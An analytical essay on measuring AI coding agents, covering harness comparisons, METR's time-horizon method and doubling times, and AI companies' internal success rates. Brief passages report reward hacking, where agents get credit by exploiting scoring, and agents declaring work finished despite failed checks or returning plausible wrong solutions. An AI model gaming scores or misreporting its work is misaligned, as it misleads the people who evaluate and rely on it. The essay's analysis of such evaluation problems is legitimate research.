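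Larger context windows reduce the need for careful context management, but longer tasks increase it again. This may be why the most striking harness effect on a frontier model comes from long games. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in another that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Both results came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference is not progress over time. It shows that the best models can still depend heavily on their harness when a task is long and unfamiliar enough. For forecasts that coding agents will move from one-hour bug fixes to month-long projects, this result matters more than the near-ties on SWE-bench.

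**Tuning to the test.** Developers can also let an agent improve its own harness. In a typical search, one agent reads the logs of failed attempts, edits the harness's prompts, tools or memory, reruns the benchmark, and repeats. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a task that involved building a graphics program. Under the original harness, the agent used much of its allowance on huge downloads, then declared the job finished even though its checks had failed. After the edit, it worked in smaller stages, inspected each download before continuing, and repaired the failed check before finishing.

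*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that ten rounds of automatic editing, which took about 32 hours, raised a harness's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Almost all of the improvement came on the easy and medium tasks. The score on the hard tasks rose only from 51.7% to 53.3%.

But the search used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a later method of this kind, does the same and explains that Terminal-Bench is too small and expensive to split. A harness that an agent has edited after seeing its failures on 89 tasks may contain advice that helps only with those tasks. Picking the best of several versions inflates the score further. If ten harnesses are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points too high.

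When *Agentic Harness Engineering* tested its improved harness on SWE-bench Verified without further changes, the gain mostly disappeared, at least on the projects with published breakdowns. On 75 tasks from the mathematics library SymPy, the original harness and three automatically improved ones all scored between 68.0% and 70.7%, a difference of two tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared harness search with a much simpler use of the same computing budget, which is to attempt each task five times and choose one of the answers. They ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average scores were:

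| Method | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Harness search | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Five attempts, keep one | 72.3% | 82.0% |

The five attempts in the last column have an advantage that is rare on an ordinary job, because the benchmark's own tests pick out a correct answer. The middle column is closer to real use, because the model has to judge its own attempts. There, harness search did slightly worse than no search. Wang and colleagues also found that the improved harnesses carried over poorly to tasks outside the search. On the games in ARC-AGI-3, however, searching for a better harness beat repeated attempts in a fixed one by 80%. So automatic search works for some tasks, but apparently not for ordinary command-line ones, which today's harnesses already handle well.

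A difference of a few points between two single runs is often due to chance. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues that ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified without changing it. Each agent's scores still varied, by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the agent. *Harness or Model?* (2026) notes that no harness lets researchers set a sampling seed, so they can't remove this variation by fixing the random numbers.

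A single run can easily mislead. In the first round, HY4-Preview passed 26 of the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode, a difference of 11 points. In the second round, it passed 24 in every harness. A larger test can also mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have been significant under a standard test. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, advertises a smaller gain for its own harness, 2.4 points over Claude Code.

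A few large differences cannot be explained in any of these four ways. Zheng and colleagues gave every harness the full adapter, the same tasks and the same time limit. They found that a small model, Qwen 3.6-flash, solved 38.5% of the tasks in the harness GenericAgent and 62.8% in Hermes Agent. The stronger GLM 5.1 solved 62.9% and 73.1%, respectively. Both harnesses are general-purpose and were not built mainly for programming. GenericAgent also cost much less per task.

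In several of these studies, changing the harness affects weaker models more. Inkling, the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models, had by far the largest spread between harnesses. On Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 varied by 2 points and Qwen3.8-27B by 9. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since two harnesses can't be 20 points apart when both score above 90%. A strong model may also recover from an awkward tool or a missing instruction that would make a weak one fail. In either case, a better harness should add less to bug-fixing scores as models improve.

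### One harness through 35 releases

Most of these experiments compare different harnesses from about the same time. Testing whether gains from harness work accumulate requires following a single harness as its developers change it.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, the harness that Alibaba's Qwen team makes for its own models, using the same model throughout. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 attempts. At the time, Qwen Code's developers were publishing about ten releases a week, and OpenCode's about 18. Microsoft's mature, widely used code editor VS Code averaged fewer than one.

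The share of tasks solved did not measurably improve across these releases. It averaged 30.5% and moved between 23% and 39% without a significant trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Two attempts at the same task with the same release had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, so some of the movement between releases is noise. Token use did rise, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

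With only 50 tasks, the experiment could have missed a slow rise of a few points. More seriously, developers adapt a harness to the newest models, so new features in Qwen Code may have barely helped the model in the experiment but greatly helped its successors.

Liu and Han also ran a small test of a new model in an old harness, using Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and a version of Claude Code from 1 September 2025. The model passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 36, 35 and 35 in a current version. The old version cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it did not turn on extended reasoning by default. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line from the current version made no detectable difference.

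The old version came out almost three months before the releases of November 2025. One suggestion in the debate over those releases was that a change to Claude Code, rather than the new model, had caused the jump that developers noticed. If the product changes made that autumn and the following year had been essential for fixing bugs, the old version should have done much worse. But it did about as well on 45 tasks with a single model, which favours the model as the explanation for this kind of work.

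### What a harness swap leaves out

A harness can contribute to progress without showing up in these comparisons, because companies train models inside harnesses. During reinforcement learning, the model practises with a particular set of tools. It learns to use them well, and it may also learn to plan, check its work and recover from errors without instructions from the harness. Guo and colleagues call this internalisation. A researcher can then move the model to a simpler harness with little loss in performance, and will credit the model alone with skills it acquired by training in the old one.

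Training of this kind can also tie a model to its harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the same models without that training varied far less. A vendor's model might therefore perform much better in the vendor's own harness than tests in a neutral harness would indicate.

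The available tests show only weak signs that leading models do better in their own developer's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than elsewhere on Liu and Han's hard tasks. On the larger set it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek's own harness passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in line with the other three harnesses. METR used the general model GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI adapted for coding. METR thinks the adapted version might be much better at using Codex, but doubts that this would more than double the length of task the agent can complete.

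A larger omission is the user. In every experiment so far, the agent received a written task and worked alone until it finished or ran out of time. Most people who use Claude Code or Codex read what the agent is doing, answer its questions and correct it. METR gives this as one possible reason the commercial harnesses did not stand out. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 wrote a short report and offered to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user.

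Features that help people supervise an agent can make it far more useful without changing its benchmark score. Claude Code's planning mode lets a programmer correct a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code, and running several sessions at once lets one person supervise more work. The way an agent fails also affects the person using it. In Vats and Golev's tests, Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, while another harness, OpenHands, more often returned a plausible but wrong solution. Both count as failures on a benchmark, but a programmer may need an hour to discover that a plausible solution is wrong.

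The experiments indicate that any good harness will do when agents fix well-described bugs on their own, and that most of the past year's improvement on such work probably came from the models. No one has yet measured how much harness improvements have helped programmers who work alongside an agent, or how much they will help on jobs that last for weeks.

### What a better harness is worth in months

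If harnesses help more than these experiments suggest, and someone builds one that doubles the time horizon, later milestones would arrive one doubling time earlier. This follows from the formula given earlier, in which multiplying the horizon once by k brings later milestones forward by d × log₂ k months, where d is the doubling time in months.

If the horizon doubles every four months, a harness that doubles the horizon equals four months of progress. A harness that lengthens it by only 20% equals 4 × log₂ 1.2, or about one month.

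The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what would happen if harnesses stopped improving. A doubling time of four months means three doublings a year. If better models supplied two of them and better harnesses the third, then without further harness gains the horizon would double every six months, and growth would fall by a third. That would be a noticeable slowdown but not a stall, which, as defined earlier, requires growth to fall by more than half. For the loss of harness gains to cause a stall, harnesses would have to be supplying more than one and a half of the three doublings, multiplying the horizon by more than 2.8 every year. The results with the year-old version of Claude Code showed no sign of a gain that large, at least on bug fixes.

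## How long a task agents can finish, and how fast that grows

The calculations at the end of the last section assumed a doubling time of four months. Such figures come mostly from METR, and many forecasts of AI progress start from its chart of time horizons. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." Part of its appeal is that a time horizon has no maximum. An agent that solves 99% of SWE-Bench Pro can barely raise its score, but a ten-hour horizon can grow to twenty hours if there are tasks long enough to measure it.

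### From human times to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any single step. The time a human expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, so if that relationship holds, task length can be used to estimate difficulty.

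To measure how long its tasks are, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

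Next, the agent attempts every task six times. Each attempt ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. Programs and people then search the records for reward hacks, in which an agent gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Several reviewers check the suspicious attempts and decide how to score them.

METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) sets out the formulas in a note on its modelling assumptions, and they amount to

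p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the agent's probability of success, and h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

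horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is shorter.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster. That success rate is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

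### What a horizon implies for longer tasks

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a horizon of 8 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. Then (1/4)^(1/β) = 1.5/8, which gives β ≈ 0.83. A 40-hour task, or one work week, is five times as long as the 50% horizon, and 5^0.83 is about 3.8, so the agent's chance of finishing it is 1/(1 + 3.8), or about 21%.

Some jobs are worth handing to an agent only if it almost never fails. For a 98% success rate, the same curve gives a horizon of about four minutes, but METR's data can't support taking that figure literally. In a note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

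A real agent can have an even flatter curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first estimated horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure is about the same as for older models. The way the curve is fitted may be partly responsible for the apparent lack of improvement on shorter tasks. As METR explains, the curve has only two adjustable numbers. When an agent starts to solve more of the hardest tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% estimate can fall even though the agent is no worse at short tasks.

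Taken at face value, those two figures give Opus 4.5 a 22% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, slightly better than the hypothetical agent with the much longer 50% horizon. At the time, METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more to check such a prediction against. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty term it had mistakenly left in the fit, and the correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

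### Doubling times from 207 days to 89

To get a doubling time, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The result depends heavily on which models go into the fit. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated a much shorter doubling time for that year than for the whole series (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). METR's January 2026 table, based on a larger set of tasks, shows the same pattern.

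| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

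The three January figures come from one set of measurements and differ only in the starting date. Growth may have sped up around 2024, or the shortest window may make it look faster than it is. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the estimate since 2023 but none for the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For the January table, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 228. Growth since 2024 was 17-fold a year on the new set, compared with tenfold on the old one (a doubling time of 109 days), though the models were largely the same. The trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks simply have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

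*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a separate set of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a similar pace, with horizons doubling about every five months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But the horizons themselves are quite different. GPT-4's is 24 minutes on the WeirdML tasks and roughly 4 minutes on METR's, while Opus 4.6's is 38 hours on the WeirdML tasks and 12 hours on METR's. The growth rate therefore deserves more trust than the number of hours estimated for any particular model.

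Even the growth rate is hard to measure over short periods. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little left to set an upper limit with. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

A quick calculation supports him. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out six months later. The newer model should have reached about 6.6 hours if horizons double every 207 days, or 14.7 hours if they double every 89 days. Both predictions fall well inside the interval. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because every model is tested on the same tasks and an unlucky choice of tasks tends to move all the scores together. Still,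 observers could not have told from any single release which trend they were on.

### METR's update of November 2026

By the spring, METR was running out of tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Press accounts put the new doubling time at about 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week.

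A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in the January table and almost the same as the 109 days from the old tasks. So the update gives no sign of growth faster than January's highest estimate, or of a stall, which would require a doubling time above 178 days if 89 days is the recent trend. But the tasks have changed again, so differences of this size may not mean much.

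The estimate of a working week, or 40 hours, needs wide error bars. METR's intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, which here would mean 20 to 80 hours. They have been wider still for models that solve nearly every task in the set.

The new open-ended tasks test work whose quality a program can't easily check. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

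In the same article, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements may be compatible, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would want to use. If so, the models improved noticeably in a year but still produced nothing of practical value to METR.

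Together, the two statements support extrapolation less than either does alone. Moving from clearly bad to borderline is progress, but two labels a year apart don't give a growth rate, and nobody has a way to measure the quality of an evaluation in human hours. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR has also tried to use money to measure how well agents do open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements were gone.

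People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour, for each further 1% gain in speed. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the test predates the newest models, but the result fits a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents are quick and cheap on small jobs but fall behind people as the budget grows.

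### A second trend, and how independent it is

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It can keep rising after individual benchmarks have saturated, as long as harder ones replace them.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, finds 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. By that rule of thumb, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one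 every 3.7 months.

These results are close to METR's but only partly independent of them. The rule of thumb comes from METR's measurements, so the conversion carries over any error in them. Most of the benchmarks behind an index like this also consist of tasks that a computer can grade. The ECI does use more tests and shows a steadier line, which makes it less likely that a few odd tasks in METR's set produced the whole trend.

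The essay also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He based this on Anthropic's internal capability index, without running any tasks of that length. The estimate is consistent with a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, but it is weak evidence of how agents do on company work, where success rates are much lower even for tasks of a few hours. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

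Whether the index shows an acceleration depends on which models are counted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a warning that the index measures easily checked tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi grants that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. A single jump would be a one-off gain rather than a lasting increase in pace.

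### Weak spots at the long end

The longest tasks have the most influence on estimates for new models, but METR knows the least about them. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five, and the rest had only estimated times.

Random errors in those times barely affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3.

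An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem because it distorts the measured growth rate. Suppose that horizons double every six months, and that METR gets the short tasks right but thinks the long ones take people twice as long as they do. Over two years, as agents move from short tasks to long ones, the true horizon doubles four times but the chart shows five doublings, so the doubling time looks like 4.8 months. The bias can also make growth look slower than it is. If METR gives the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

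**How to score cheating.** How METR's reviewers score reward hacks can substantially change an agent's time horizon. Suppose, using the curve from the worked example (β = 0.83), that an agent passes 40% of its runs on 16-hour tasks honestly, passes 20% by cheating and fails the rest. Its 50% horizon is about 26 hours if the cheating counts as success, 16 hours if reviewers throw those runs out, and about 10 hours if they count them as failures. Counting them as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the agent is reliable. But it may underestimate the agent's ability, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly.

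The tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained, they come with clear instructions, and a program can score them. People attempt them with no knowledge of the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as something a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who has worked on the same code for years might need far less time. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

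Task selection makes this worse. Like other benchmark builders, METR mostly writes tasks just beyond what current models can do, and AI companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to write tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on, which is hard for a small organisation.

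Task length also isn't a good measure of difficulty everywhere. METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A programmer who builds websites has to do this as well as write code. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer. The METR author who mentions this result writes that he still doesn't know why.

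### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

Sceptics often object that nothing grows exponentially for ever and the chart probably shows the early part of an S-curve, in which growth starts fast and then levels off. METR replies that it has seen no evidence of slowing. An exponential fits the data much better than a straight line (steady growth by a fixed number of hours) or a hyperbolic curve (growth whose doubling time keeps getting shorter). METR doesn't fit an S-curve because tiny changes in the early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

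That is a sound reason not to publish a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and either doubles every four months indefinitely, or grows at nearly the same rate at first but approaches a ceiling of 80 hours.

| | Exponential | S-curve with an 80-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 8 hours | 7.4 hours |
| After two years | 64 hours | 36 hours |
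| After three years | 512 hours | 69 hours |

After one year, nobody could tell the two scenarios apart. Even after two years, the exponential figure is only 1.8 times the S-curve figure, which is within METR's usual margin of error for a single model. On this S-curve, growth falls to half its initial rate when the horizon reaches 40 hours. That takes about 25 months, so a stall would begin only a month after the two-year measurement. Several consecutive models would have to fall below the exponential trend before anyone could be confident that growth had slowed, and testers would need enough long tasks to measure them all.

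The growth rate could also increase. An AI system that could do any intellectual task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The AI Futures Project includes this possibility in its forecasts through a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. METR's author notes that changing this parameter alone can move the project's date for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for setting it.

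### From a working week to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week, so a 40-hour horizon has to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 20 months, until the summer of 2028. At the seven-month pace of the 2025 paper, it takes about 40 months, until early 2030.

Mistakes about today's level matter less. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 20 hours rather than 40, the milestone comes one doubling later, which is 3.6 months on the fast trend and seven on the slow one. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% delays the milestone longer. If the gap between the two horizons stays as wide as in the worked example, the 80% horizon reaches the milestone 2.4 doublings after the 50% one, which is about nine months on the fast trend and 17 on the slow one.

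It isn't clear what a horizon of a working year would mean for an employer. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve colleagues, customers and changes of plan. The METR author says we can't tell from these tasks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely alone, because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a human. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work agents can take over. An agent that needs help half as often may get into more complicated trouble, which takes a person longer to fix.

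If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to seven, growth would slow to 51% of its earlier rate, slightly too small a drop to count as a stall. A prediction that progress won't stall could therefore be correct even if a year-long horizon arrived 19 months later than the recent trend implies.

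## How agents do on real work inside AI companies

Coding agents fail at real work inside AI companies far more often than their benchmark horizons suggest, but it is harder to tell how fast they are improving at it. METR can compare models because its tasks come with clear instructions and, in most cases, a program to score them. Staff at AI companies use agents on work that nobody designed as a test, and the companies keep records of it. OpenAI published success rates from such records in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

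### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's September post covers tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents from January to July. Those members include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI used another AI agent, an "agentic classifier", to judge from records of the coding agents' work whether each task had succeeded. The company excluded tasks whose outcome it couldn't establish and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need.

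Success in that post did not mean that the agent had worked alone. In over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person stepped in at least once. The November update reports what agents complete on their own, and OpenAI also revised its method, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series. OpenAI now gives these success rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
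|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The following rates come from OpenAI's update and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
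| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The software engineering result in the last row is hard to reconcile with benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the best agents solve more than 99% of the tasks. METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones, quoted in Transformer, helps explain the contrast. Few of METR's tasks require an agent to use a scarce resource efficiently, and very few penalize a single mistake. Launching a training run involves both, since one wrong setting can waste a lot of expensive computing time.

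The true rates may be lower still if the classifier accepts bad work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. But some evidence of improvement doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance also fell at the office hours several teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

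### The "research intern"

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the target. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's Noam Brown had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

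Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The published rates allow a rough outside check. If we treat the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints), METR's curve passes through both October rates when β is about 0.66 and the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. On that curve, an agent working alone has a 17% chance of finishing a job that takes a person three eight-hour days.

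That doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time. But an intern who could work unsupervised for three days and usually come back with a result would be better than what OpenAI measured.

Researchers nevertheless use agents a great deal. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers agents could replace. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These researchers work for the company that sells the product,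 but their preference makes sense even if agents fail half the time. A failed attempt loses them little time when they can spot it quickly and have several other agents running.

### Google's figures

Ramez Naam, the critic of time-horizon charts mentioned earlier, reads Google's chart as showing a horizon of about nine minutes at an 80% success rate on work inside the company. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't give a growth rate.

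Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. It reports that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

Agents at Google do take part in much bigger jobs. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* says they are helping to move large codebases, some with more than 800,000 lines, from C and C++ to Rust. This is compatible with a nine-minute horizon because a migration can be split into many small pieces, and engineers can check each piece against the old program. If a piece fails, the agent can try again.

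### Naam's argument

Naam (2026) made a sceptical case about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In November, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he turned to the charts that many forecasters rely on. He begins with METR's time horizons at 80% success, which rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons.

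Naam uses the company records to estimate an 80% horizon of nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project's forecast of very fast progress, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Worse performance on real work than on benchmarks would not by itself refute the forecasts of rapid growth. If agents were 33 times worse on real work but improved at the benchmark rate, every milestone would arrive about five doublings late, or 18 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Naam accepts this and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. His case against the growth forecasts therefore depends on his separate claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's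 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

### Checking the ratios

Naam's ratios imply a baseline of 8.8 hours for one company (33 times 16 minutes) and 6.2 hours for the other (41 times nine minutes), presumably because their models have different index scores. Both baselines are conversions from the index, not METR measurements. If Mythos Preview's measured four hours were the baseline for both, the ratios would fall to 15 and 27.

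The higher baseline is still reasonable for OpenAI's models. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, at least four times its 80% horizon. If GPT-6 Astra has a similar ratio and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be ten hours or less.

Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment favours the agents, which works against his argument, but the result depends heavily on how many tasks were impossible. Without any adjustment, the curve through the two October rates gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If one task in ten was impossible, agents succeeded on a larger share of the rest, and the horizon rises to 26 minutes. If one in five was impossible, it rises to 44 minutes, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to 12-fold. Naam had more data than these two rates, and he writes that the uncertainty in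 the adjustment barely changes his conclusions.

The two sides may also measure human time differently. An expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR times. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take more than two hours by METR's measure. Naam addresses this difference, replying that the gaps are "not a mere ten-fold". He is right that it can't explain all of a 33-fold or 41-fold gap. But dividing both by ten leaves gaps of about three and four, or six or seven months of progress at METR's pace. Combined with the more generous adjustment for impossible tasks, the tenfold difference would remove nearly all of OpenAI's gap. These are upper-end assumptions, and the true gap is probably larger than that, but the 33-fold figure is not well established.

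### What the 80% bar does to growth

Naam's claim about growth matters more for whether progress will continue, and it too depends on the success rate he chose. The curve through OpenAI's two March rates has β close to 1, and the one through the October rates is flatter. Together they imply:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
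| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

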